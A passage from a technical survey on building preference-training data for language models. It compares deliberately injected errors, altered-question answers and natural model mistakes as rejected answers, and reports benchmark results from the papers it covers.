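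RISE guards against this with an additional term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r<0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

The last term is the negative log-likelihood of the correct text, which is the loss used when a model learns to imitate. Here $r$ is $\log\rho$ for that text, so the term applies only when the correct text has become less likely than it was before training. Its weight $\lambda$ is 0.05.

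Leaving out the likelihood term made less difference than the theory might suggest. Accuracy on MATH fell from 59.9 to 59.4 percent for Qwen2-7B and from 51.0 to 50.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. In safety experiments, Razin and colleagues found that a likelihood term helped less than removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations in the model. RISE could hardly remove all such pairs, since it makes the answers in each pair similar on purpose. But they also found that overlap in wording did not reliably identify the harmful pairs, so a small edit distance is only a rough warning sign.

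### How much of the gain comes from the planted errors

Xu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9 points on MATH for Qwen2-7B, although the scores in their table differ by 7.7. Their ablations give a rough estimate of how much each part of the method contributed. GSM8K, the other benchmark here, consists of grade-school word problems.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
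| Pairs of sampled solutions only | 88.3 | 58.2 |
| Edited pairs only | 88.0 | 58.1 |
| Both | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| Imitation of the correct solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 |

Steps that a model edited on instruction to contain errors worked about as well as sampled mistakes when each was used alone, but adding the edited steps to sampled pairs contributed less than two points. Training a model to imitate the correct solutions, without any wrong answers, reached 59.1 percent.

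Imitation did lower the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, from 43.9 to 31.1 percent, while the RISE model scored 47.5 percent. Ordinary DPO on sampled pairs also avoided the drop, with a score of 45.1 percent, so most of the protection seems to come from preference training in general and only a little from the edits.

The error counts are the best evidence for the edits. RISE reduced wrong substitutions and missing terms, and ordinary DPO did not. Misunderstandings of the problem became more common under both methods, though the increase was slightly smaller under RISE. GPT-4o did this classification as well, and a manual check agreed with it in 46 of 50 cases.

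Naming the kind of error in the prompt seems to make little difference. Training on wrong answers from a prompt that only told the model to introduce an error gave 59.7 percent on MATH, compared with 59.9 percent for the specific prompts. RISE's advantage over ordinary DPO shrank with a more capable base model, Qwen2.5-7B, where RISE scored 75.06 percent on MATH and DPO scored 75.00.

### Rewriting whole answers around a named error

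SeaPO injects errors into answers to general questions, using a prompt that names and describes the type of error. Rao and colleagues took the good answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and trained mainly with KTO.

In one example, a user asks about the era of Descartes. The good answer describes the idea that the physical world is made of atoms, calls it the atomic theory and adds that it is a core principle of modern science. When prompted to hallucinate, the model replaced the atoms with dancing "tiny invisible fairies" and renamed the idea the fairy theory, but kept the sentence about modern science. Most readers could reject this answer without training. An edit also carries over any faults in the original, and this original was already questionable because Descartes denied that atoms exist.

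The logic example, which is subtler, concerns Thoreau's line about a man who falls out of step because he hears a different drummer. The good answer explains this as following one's own path. The edited answer instead explains that the man can't hear the drummer the others hear, but it keeps the original advice to follow one's own passions, which the new explanation doesn't support.

The main results show accuracy before and after SeaPO. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU tests factual knowledge. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are tempting because they are common misconceptions, and its column gives the share of questions the model answered correctly. The average also includes a second TruthfulQA measure.

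| Model | MATH | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 28.0 → 25.8 | 75.1 → 72.2 | 68.5 → 62.9 | 75.5 → 79.5 | 65.7 → 64.7 | 36.2 → 55.0 | 57.3 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.4 → 30.9 | 61.0 → 64.1 | 45.6 → 44.7 | 70.5 → 69.2 | 59.5 → 59.3 | 30.5 → 39.3 | 49.1 → 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 → 56.5 | 72.5 → 75.4 | 67.5 → 67.0 | 88.7 → 88.6 | 72.8 → 72.5 | 42.4 → 60.2 | 64.3 → 70.2 |
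| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.1 → 53.9 | 85.6 → 90.7 | 73.7 → 78.9 | 89.1 → 88.5 | 79.7 → 79.3 | 51.5 → 52.5 | 71.3 → 73.3 |

All four models' averages rise, and they end up 1.8 to 4.5 points higher than after training on UltraFeedback's original rejected answers. But TruthfulQA makes up two of the seven scores in each average. With those two excluded, training lowers Llama3-8B's average from 62.6 to 61.0, barely changes the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, and raises those of the two larger Qwen models by between two and three points. Training on the original UltraFeedback pairs left Llama3-8B's maths scores unchanged and lowered its BBH score by less than a point, so its losses seem to come from the rewritten answers rather than from preference training itself.

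Rao and colleagues also varied how bad the rewritten answers were. They prompted for errors at four levels, from a few small mistakes to an answer that was almost entirely wrong, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set:

| Severity | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
| Minor | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
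| Major | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

The averages rise with severity and then collapse. Rao and colleagues conclude that the errors need to be recognisable but that the answer must keep a reasonable quality. They had a judge score the answers on structure, fluency and similar qualities while ignoring factual errors. The minor, moderate and major versions scored 7.30, 7.05 and 6.51 out of 10, and the critical ones 3.46. Critical answers are therefore also badly written, which could explain the collapse instead of the amount of falsehood, because a model could learn to avoid them without learning to detect false claims. The result at the minor end may be weaker because nearly all of the penalised text was correct. Both explanations are inferences that the experiment doesn't test.

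The pattern is also less clear on individual benchmarks than in the average. Training on minor errors gave the best MATH score, and every level of severity left the GSM8K score below the untrained model's. The paper's main recipe, which mixes answers containing logic, correctness and hallucination errors, averaged 70.2, so specifying the error types added 1.7 points to the best average in this table.

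A further test varied the model that wrote the errors. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 66.4 after training on errors from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 70.2 with its own errors and 71.0 with those of a 72-billion-parameter model. The difference between the first two averages comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and over the other five scores both are 72.0. Larger models seem to write more useful errors overall, but a small model can apparently introduce errors into calculations just as usefully and is weaker at inventing plausible falsehoods.

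Rao and colleagues mention in passing that injecting hallucinations often comes with noticeably shorter outputs, and that short answers can hurt performance on reasoning tasks. They give no lengths, and "outputs" could mean either the rewritten answers or what the model writes after training. If the rewritten answers are shorter, length distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones, and the method, unlike RISE, has no filter to catch this.

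### A good answer to another question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) wanted to train an LLM judge without human preference labels. A model first answers a user's question, which gives the chosen answer. It then writes a modified question that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original and answers that one well. This second answer becomes the rejected answer to the original question.

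Applied to the question about the Earth's atmosphere, this could produce a question about the atmosphere of Mars and the answer "Carbon dioxide, at about 95 percent." Filed under the Earth question, the answer is false. Had the model written "The atmosphere of Mars is about 95 percent carbon dioxide", the sentence would be true but beside the point. Either way the model was trying to get something right. (It does know the purpose to some extent, because the prompt also says that the new answer should not be a good response to the original question.)

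The researchers started with 20,582 reasoning questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral, an open model, wrote both answers to each question. For each pair of answers, a judge model wrote up to 15 explanations, each with a verdict. The researchers kept one explanation whose verdict matched the label and discarded pairs that had none. They trained Llama3-70B-Instruct to imitate the kept explanations, and the improved judge wrote the explanations for the next round.

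After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, rose from 75.4 to 88.3 percent. A judge trained in the same way on human-labelled pairs reached 87.0. Nearly all of the improvement came in safety and in difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 58.9 to 84.2 percent. Reasoning gained only 2.5 points, and agreement with human raters on MT-Bench, another benchmark, rose only from 77.8 to 78.9 percent.

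The paper also reports a rare direct comparison between the altered-question prompt and one that simply asked for a bad response, using the same questions. The judge trained on the requested bad responses scored 80.7 on RewardBench, against 83.8 for the judge trained with altered questions. Both beat the untrained judge's 75.4, so asking for a bad response did work. The 3.1-point gap comes from a single comparison, and incidental choices had effects of a similar size. For example, changing which models wrote the answers and explanations moved the score between 80.0 and 83.9.

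Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. One plausible reason is that an answer to a nearby question has the tone and organisation of a normal answer, so a judge has to compare it with the question to see what is wrong, whereas a model told to write badly may produce something obviously sloppy. Another possible reason is that many pairs in RewardBench's difficult chat category have a worse answer that responds to a neighbouring instruction, so the altered-question judge was trained on much the same task. If so, its advantage might shrink on a test of factual errors. Both explanations are inferences, and the paper doesn't give the category scores behind the 80.7, which would help to decide between them.

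Later judges have kept this method for open-ended questions. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses it, and *J1* (2025) reuses the same data, with 17,000 WildChat prompts. For its 5,000 maths prompts, J1 takes sampled solutions that don't match the known answer, because an answer key makes it unnecessary to write wrong ones deliberately.

A judge sees the question and both answers, so it can learn that an answer is bad for this question only. Training the answering model on such pairs is riskier, because it lowers the probability of text that would be right elsewhere. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, studied this with sampled failures, such as a good answer with three bullet points where the user wanted two. For some of these failures, they wrote a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies and added a reversed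 pair, in which that answer is preferred. On held-out examples, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly under the new prompt rose from 6.8 to 62.3 percent. DPO lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score in the third turn of multilingual conversations from 69.5 to 66.1 without the reversed pairs, but raised it to 70.5 with them.

The altered-question method could add such pairs with almost no extra work, since it already produces a question that the rejected answer fits. Error injection could not add them, because 5 × 40 + 15 = 225 is wrong whatever the question is.

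### What the developer controls

Some methods give tighter control than any of these. In *MARD* (2026), a project on predicting drug interactions, a program changes only the block that holds the final answer. The reasoning before it stays byte-for-byte identical, so a model can't use style, length or hedging to tell which answer is wrong. However, the rejected answer then contains sound reasoning followed by a conclusion that doesn't match it, and a model could learn to reject the mismatch without learning anything about drugs.

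*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) instead turns a wrong answer into a right one. When both of a model's attempts at a maths problem fail, its method corrects a wrong solution and uses the corrected version as the chosen answer. The chosen and rejected answers may share their opening steps and diverge where the model went wrong. This keeps some of the closeness of an edited pair, but the rejected answer is still a mistake sampled from the model.

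| Construction | Topic | Length | Place of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Same | Nearly equal, by the distance filter | One step, which the method selects |
| SeaPO | Same | Not controlled | Anywhere in the answer |
| Altered question | Close, but shifted | Not controlled | In the fit between question and answer |
| *MARD* | Same | Equal except in the final block | Final answer only |
| *Mining or Synthesis?* | Same | Not controlled | Wherever the model went wrong |

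### Checking that the edited answer is wrong

RISE has no such check, so it can miss edits that leave a step correct. If the model swaps the 5 and the 40 in the lamp example, the step reads 40 × 5 + 15 = 215 and is still right. The distance filter would keep this edit because it tests only whether the change is small, and DPO would then push the model away from a correct step. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that maths is so sensitive to error that any change to a number or symbol breaks the solution, and that even small models can inject errors almost without fail. For arithmetic, a calculator would catch most edits that leave a step correct.

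Another model usually checks answers written in ordinary prose. Rao and colleagues had two large models decide whether each answer contained the error type in question. Qwen2.5-72B found logic errors in 11,249 of the original answers and 45,815 of the rewritten ones, and hallucinations in 6,515 of the originals and 47,069 of the rewritten ones. Llama3.1-70B gave similar counts. Injection works most of the time, but SeaPO also trains on the rewritten answers in which the judges didn't find the requested error. These are roughly 26 to 39 percent of the rewritten answers if the judges looked at all 64,000 prompts, though the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

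*FormalRx* (2026), which is about translating mathematical statements into a formal language, filters its wrong answers twice. Claude Sonnet 4 injected errors into 17,000 correct translations to produce 70,000 faulty candidates. About 56,000 of them compiled, meaning they were at least valid statements in the formal language. A second model then compared each of these with a list of error types, and 52,521 passed. Compilation removes errors too crude to be useful, and the second model removes candidates that don't contain the error they are labeled with.

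The filter in *Self-Taught Evaluators* is weaker than it looks. If the judge agrees with a label with probability $p$ on each attempt, the pair survives 15 attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{15}.$$

Even if a judge prefers the supposedly worse answer nine times out of ten, the pair is still kept 79 percent of the time. When the two answers are equally good, $p$ is about one half and the pair is almost always kept. One of the paper's examples seems to be such a case. A user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers do the same calculation and get 35 percent. One calls the result a "percentage difference" and the other a "percentage increase". The explanation that went with this pair identifies no error in either answer and favors the first for its more specific term. Training a judge on this explanation teaches it to justify a preference between answers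 that are about equally good.

*Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* filters its reversed pairs more strictly, keeping only those whose preference is clear in a separate judging step. It kept 282 of 316 candidates, and a blind human audit supported the direction of the preferences.

None of these checks shows that an injected error resembles one the model would make on its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measured this resemblance for multiplication. A program drew 10,000 candidate errors at each point where the model failed, and these included nearly all of the model's own errors.

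## How do answers written to be wrong compare with natural mistakes?

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, David Wu, Shreyas Kapur, Anant Sahai and Stuart Russell found that a model can catch an injected error much more easily than its own mistake, even when the two look exactly alike. They used arithmetic and small Sudokus to test whether practice on injected errors prepares a model for natural ones. Many preference pairs rely on that assumption, though this experiment did not use preference pairs.

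### Learning to catch injected errors

Wu and colleagues used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers in written steps and filling in a 4×4 Sudoku. For each task, the researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned only from correct solutions, and the other learned from a set in which a program had put one to four errors into 20 percent of the solutions.

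In one multiplication, a correct step adds 9872 and 86380 to get 96252. The program could replace this sum with 106252, as if someone had carried an extra 1. After the wrong step came the line "Ah! I made a mistake" and then a line with the correct step. Training rewarded the model for predicting those two lines but not the wrong step, so the model practised noticing and correcting errors without practising making them.

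To make the errors realistic, the researchers read the mistakes of models trained on correct solutions, sorted them into six types, and tuned the frequency of each type to maximize a separate model's accuracy. Half of the errors in addition steps were carrying errors, and most of the others changed one or two digits.

To test the result, a solution containing an error was cut off right after the first wrong step, and the error-trained copy continued from there. The copy counted as recognising the error if its next line admitted it, and as correcting it if the line after that was right. The injected errors came from the program. The natural errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions, so they were not strictly the tested copy's own.

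| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition stayed reasonably high only for Qwen on multiplication, and even there the rate of successful correction fell from 99 to 40 percent. When Qwen failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time. The training also did little for final accuracy. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication, and on Sudoku it rose by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama but did not improve for Gemma.

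### Why realistic errors were not enough

The program rarely missed the mistakes the models really made in multiplication. In the check described earlier, its proposals included the model's exact error in 95.3 percent of cases for Qwen, 99.0 percent for Gemma and 96.0 percent for Llama. In 70 percent of Qwen's failures, the program gave that error a probability above 15 percent. The researchers report no such check for Sudoku, so mistakes the program missed could explain part of the fall there, the steepest in the table.

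For multiplication, the difference has to lie somewhere else, and the likeliest place is the context. Let $c$ be a partly finished solution and $e$ a wrong next step. The two kinds of error then have the distributions

$$P_{\text{inj}}(c,e) = P_{\text{inj}}(c)\,P_{\text{inj}}(e\mid c), \qquad P_{\text{nat}}(c,e) = P_{\text{nat}}(c)\,P_{\text{nat}}(e\mid c).$$

The coverage check concerned only $P(e \mid c)$, and only at points where the model had already made an error. During training, the program chose locations at random from all the steps of a solution, most of which the model could do correctly, whereas natural errors occur at the steps it can't do.

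The difference between injected and natural errors matters because a model might learn to spot errors by flagging any step it would not have written. It would catch an incorrect 106252 if its own calculation gave 96252, but not if it made the same carrying error and also got 106252. A model can therefore score very well on injected errors while missing the ones it would make itself. This explanation is partly inference, but it fits the repeated wrong steps, where the model still assigned the highest probability to the original step even after its output acknowledged a mistake. The remedy isn't obvious, since more elaborate ways of choosing the error locations brought no improvement.

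Checking a sum may be as hard as doing it, so Wu and colleagues added the Sudoku task, in which anyone can check a move against its row, column and box without being able to find the move. The extra training raised accuracy more on Sudoku than on multiplication, but Qwen's recognition of natural errors was worst on Sudoku.

It is unclear how far this carries over to preference pairs, because the models were tiny by current standards, the tasks were artificial, and the training was imitation of a fixed phrase, not DPO. A program also wrote the errors, whereas the methods in this report mostly use a language model. In early experiments, Wu and colleagues did try prompting language models for more realistic errors, but the models often announced that they were making a mistake or made errors that looked implausible. RISE presumably tells the model not to state that errors have been made for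 this reason. The researchers thought that worked examples in the prompt might help, and that for more complicated reasoning a prompted model might be the only practical source of errors. Their main result is therefore not direct evidence about errors that a good modern model writes on instruction, but it does rule out the argument that injected errors must be good training material because they look like real ones.

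### Whose mistake it is

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated two things that the previous experiment left together: what the error is, and whether the model takes it for its own. The test presents the same wrong answer in two ways. Either it appears in the user's message, or the researcher writes it into the model's turn and lets the model carry on from there. In both cases the model succeeds if it goes on to reach the right answer. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

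$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct}\mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct}\mid \text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

A value of 0 means that the model corrects errors equally often in both places, and 1 means that it never corrects them in its own turn. Across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, the average was 64.5 percent. The benchmark has three parts, which differ in how realistic the errors are:

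| Source of the errors | Corrected in the user's turn | Corrected in the model's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Simple wrong answers to trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4.1, told to put one mistake into a solution of a grade-school problem | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| Genuine errors from model-written solutions to harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% |

When the errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected those injected by GPT-4.1 at a rate 26 points higher than genuine ones. But the genuine errors came from harder problems, so it's impossible to tell how much of the difference is due to the errors being genuine. The difference disappeared when the errors appeared in the model's own turn.

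The tested model did not make any of these errors itself. To test models on their own mistakes, Tsui took mistakes from existing collections of model answers and showed each to the model that had made it, as if a user had written it. The figures below are all for errors in the user's turn. The last column leaves out two sets of very hard competition problems.

| Model | Injected by GPT-4.1 | Genuine, from the benchmark | Its own | Its own, easier problems |
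|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5% | 57.6% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% | 18.1% | 9.9% | 12.4% |

Qwen corrected nine in ten of the errors that GPT-4.1 wrote on instruction and about one in sixteen of its own. The comparison is uneven because a model's own errors come only from problems it got wrong, and many of those may be too hard for it. Tsui therefore treats the low figures as a lower bound on how many errors a model had the knowledge to catch. Still, this selection is part of what makes natural mistakes different, and a developer who wants a model to stop making its own mistakes is interested in the problems it gets wrong.

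Models' blind spot for errors in their own turn seems fairly easy to remove. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent, and fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced it by 76 percent. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the problem is probably much smaller in current models. When the errors were in the user's turn, Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, corrected 97.4 percent of GPT-4.1's errors and 87.7 percent of the genuine ones. When they were in its own turn, it corrected 65.5 and 57.6 percent.

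For preference data, it matters whether the rejected answer appears in the model's own turn or in someone else's. An LLM judge is given both answers as someone else's text, which makes errors easier to detect. A model that is answering a question has to detect the error in its own unfinished reply. A judge's success at detecting answers written to be wrong is therefore weak evidence about what the answering model will do.

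### Older evidence and tests from 2026

Researchers working on automatic summaries met the same problem before anyone used chat models. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) trained a system to correct factual errors in news summaries. For training data, it took human-written summaries and corrupted 30 percent of them by rule, changing a name, number, date or pronoun. That rate matched an estimate of how often real systems got facts wrong.

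The errors occurred at a realistic rate but weren't of realistic kinds. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared corruptions of this sort with the actual errors of summarization models and found a large mismatch. On one dataset of very short summaries, 60 percent of the errors made by BART, a widely used model, introduced content that the article did not contain. Error detectors trained on synthetic corruptions did poorly on real errors. Detectors trained on real errors from that dataset also failed to transfer to a second one, where models made other kinds of mistakes, so natural errors from the wrong model or task can be as unhelpful as artificial ones.

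*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports a more favorable result, though on a narrower test. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of ChatGPT that reviews code, using programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The training greatly raised the share of inserted bugs that the model caught, and both CriticGPT and an ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt caught many more of them than human reviewers did. Contractors also preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones. But training and testing on inserted bugs corresponds to the left-hand column of Wu and colleagues' results, where every model did well, so CriticGPT's catch rate for these bugs doesn't establish how many accidental bugs it would miss.

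Stronger models have not eliminated the gap. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested how well AI reviewing systems find contradictions that a language model had inserted into scientific papers. Every system did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted contradictions. The paper notes that unnatural wording may have made the insertions easier to find. Another possible reason is that a contradiction is visible within the text, while a real scientific mistake may be consistent with the rest of the paper.

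Constructed errors can look natural to people. For *CLFEC* (2026), a dataset for correcting Chinese professional writing, two annotators judged 200 constructed errors and 200 real ones, with an equal number of each error type. Each annotator rated 71.5 percent of the constructed errors as natural. One rated 89.5 percent of the real errors as natural, and the other 79.5 percent. A person who sees a single error will therefore often be unable to tell whether it is constructed or real, but the multiplication experiments show that a model can respond very differently to errors that match character for character.

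Researchers still inject errors, mainly because they then know where each error is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used 42 faulty examples that its researchers made and checked by hand, because natural mistakes could not provide the same sort of error in several formats of written reasoning. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 357 errors, at three levels from subtle to blatant, inserted into astrophysics and machine learning papers. The researchers spread the errors over several copies of each paper to keep the number per copy realistic, and they acknowledge that their list of error types may not reflect the errors scientists really make.

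### Training on bugs that nobody asked for

Injected errors could be easy to spot and still be good training material, or hard to spot and poor training material, so a score on a detection test doesn't quite measure what a developer of preference data needs to know.

The most direct comparison of natural and deliberate errors as training data comes from software. In *BugPilot* (2025), AI agents add features to existing programs, and the method keeps the cases in which they accidentally break something. *BugPilot* fine-tuned a model on examples of fixing these bugs and compared it with models trained on bugs introduced on purpose. The accidental bugs gave results 2 percent better with 1,200 training examples, about half as many as the deliberate bugs required. The model learned by imitating successful repairs, so the bugs served as exercises and not as rejected answers. But the result suggests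 that natural errors are more useful per example, at least for learning to repair code.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) combines deliberate and natural mistakes. One agent injects bugs and another tries to fix them. When a repair fails, the broken program becomes a new exercise, with an unintended mistake on top of the deliberate one. The researchers value these failed repairs because they resemble the mistakes developers make by accident.

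### Finding the step where a solution fails

For preference training, natural errors usually come from a model's own wrong solutions. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that simply pairing each wrong solution with a correct one is of little use. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new maths problems with solutions, fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on them, and sampled wrong solutions from the fine-tuned models. Standard DPO on pairs of correct and wrong solutions did no better than the fine-tuning alone, and sometimes did worse.

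The trouble is that a wrong solution usually contains several sound steps, and DPO lowers the probability of the whole text. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for the step that did the damage. For each step $i$ of a wrong solution, they estimated the chance of still reaching the right answer from there,

$$Q_i = P(\text{correct final answer}\mid \text{problem, steps } 1,\dots,i),$$

by letting the model complete the solution from that point several times. The difference $Q_i - Q_{i-1}$ is called the advantage of step $i$ in reinforcement learning, and it measures how much that step helped or hurt.

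In one problem, Betty wants a wallet that costs 100 dollars. She has half the money, her parents give her 15 dollars, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents, so she needs another 5. Suppose a model writes that Betty has 50 dollars, her grandparents give her 30, she now has 80 in total, and she needs 20 more. The estimates for these four steps might be 90, 90, 0 and 0 percent. The third step, which leaves out the parents' 15 dollars, is the first with the lowest value. The researchers call such a step the "first pit". They cut the solution off after that step and used the shortened text as the rejected answer.

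The estimates were deliberately generous because they measured the chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed, rather than the chance that a single attempt would. If one attempt succeeds 20 percent of the time, at least one of five succeeds with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67 percent. A clumsy step that the model can often recover from therefore keeps a fairly high value, and only a step that ruins the solution gets a very low one.

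With these pairs, the models performed about as well as models trained only on correct solutions to eight times as many problems. Adding correct solutions from the model itself had the same effect as doubling the number of problems. The researchers also proved that an idealised version of the method, in which both answers share all the steps before the disputed one, has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights every step by its advantage.

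RISE also compares single steps. It doesn't have to search for the error because it inserts the error itself, but it does so in a step the model had just carried out correctly. Setlur and colleagues' method needs many extra samples to locate an error, but it finds a step where the model actually went wrong. It can also expose weak steps in solutions that happened to end with the right answer. Editing a copy of such a solution would leave those weak steps in both answers.

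### Many mistakes for each good answer

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so sampling alone doesn't reveal which answers are bad. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, got around this by comparing each sample with an existing good answer. Their fine-tuned model, based on Mistral-7B, wrote 32 answers to each prompt. A second model turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method kept the answers least similar to the good one. It used one or more of these as rejected answers, always with the same chosen answer. (For 16 rejected answers it sampled 64.)

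| Training on UltraChat prompts | MT-Bench score, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.90 |
| Standard preference pairs, with other models' answers | 6.64 |
| One sampled answer, unfiltered | 6.55 |
| One sampled answer, filtered | 6.75 |
| Eight sampled answers, filtered | 6.88 |
| Sixteen sampled answers, filtered | 6.87 |

The theory behind this assumes that good answers to a question are much alike, while bad ones differ in many ways. Each pair pushes the model's parameters in a slightly different direction, and more pairs average out the noise. Let $\sigma_1^2$ be the variance that comes from the choice of good answer and $\sigma_2^2$ the variance from the choice of bad answer. If the two are uncorrelated, the share of the noise that additional bad answers can remove is

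$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

With $\sigma_2$ three times as large as $\sigma_1$, $\lambda$ is 0.9. One good answer with nine bad ones is as informative as five ordinary pairs, and adding more bad answers can never raise this above $1/(1-\lambda) = 10$ pairs. This is consistent with the flat scores between eight and sixteen. It also implies that the benefit depends on variety among the bad answers. If an instruction such as "introduce a calculation error" keeps producing the same kind of mistake, using it to write more answers should help less.

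The filter involves the same trade-off as RLCD, between accurate labels and useful pairs. As the researchers narrowed the filter to keep only the least similar answers, a growing proportion of those kept scored worse than the good answer on a separate reward model, but the trained model's performance rose and then fell. The most dissimilar answers were almost certainly bad, but many were irrelevant or too easy to tell apart from the good one. For general chat, keeping the least similar quarter worked best. SeaPO's average performance also peaked in the middle, with errors between minor and critical.

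### What near misses add

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the value of plausibility more directly. They used ARC, a set of school science questions with several options, and trained two separate add-ons to the same base model. One learned to produce correct answers and the other to produce wrong ones. To answer a question, the combined system scores each option $a$ by

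$$\log P_{+}(a\mid q) - \log P_{-}(a\mid q),$$

so an option does well if the first add-on finds it likely and the second does not. This separation let the researchers vary the wrong answers while keeping everything else fixed.

One experiment compared three sources of wrong answers for training Mistral-7B. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", "salt water" is a wrong option from the same question, "reduce the energy requirements" answers a different science question, and "is playing the piano" comes from an unrelated test. The model scored 60.0 percent before training and 66.3 percent after training on correct answers alone. Adding wrong options from the same questions raised the score to 81.2 percent. Even adding the unrelated answers raised it to about 70 percent, and adding answers to other science questions gave a score in between.

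Training required very few wrong answers. Increasing their number from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the wrong answers can't have taught the model much science and must have helped it use what it already knew. Their probability measurements support this. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones, while the add-on trained on wrong answers sharply separated the probabilities of the two.

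The near misses in this experiment were the wrong options of a multiple-choice test, which someone chose to mislead pupils, so they weren't natural mistakes. Wrong answers written on purpose can therefore be excellent training material if they are plausible enough. But the final test used the same kind of wrong options, which gave the near misses an advantage over the other two sources. They might not have that advantage with a model's own errors. The system also can't easily write its own answers, so the experiment doesn't show what near misses would do in DPO.

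### Real failures as rejected answers

Preference training can work with little data when the failure is real and frequent. For example, in *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied Google's Gemma-3-27B, which tends to write increasingly desperate replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In one, it apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance". A judge model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and 35 percent of Gemma's replies scored 5 or more, averaged over several kinds of conversation.

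The model wrote the chosen answers under instruction, while the rejected answers were natural. For the rejected answers, the researchers took 280 replies, each scoring at least 3, to unsolvable number puzzles. For the chosen answers, they added reassuring remarks to the same kind of conversation, such as telling the model that it was naturally calm. Even then, 10.5 percent of replies scored 5 or more, so the researchers kept only conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1. They then deleted the reassurance from those conversations.

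After one pass of DPO over these 280 pairs, the share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. Frustration also fell on factual questions and in ordinary chat, although the pairs contained only number puzzles. Scores on maths and reasoning benchmarks did not drop. Training the model to imitate 650 calm replies, mixed with ordinary instruction data, did not reduce frustration. The contrast suggests that the rejected answers caused most of the reduction, though the two runs also differed in their data and settings. Soligo and colleagues did not try frustrated replies written on instruction, so their result can't show that natural ones were necessary.

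After training, the model was much less likely to start breaking down, but it often couldn't recover from a breakdown already under way. When the researchers started a reply with text from an extreme breakdown, 38 percent of the trained model's continuations still scored 5 or more.

Training on sampled mistakes doesn't necessarily make a model better at recognising its errors, either. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 grade-school problems from Llama-3.1-8B to find at least one right and one wrong, then trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Its accuracy rose from 83.1 to 86.6 percent. But when asked to check its own wrong answers, it flagged only 44.7 percent of them, down from 67.8 percent before training.

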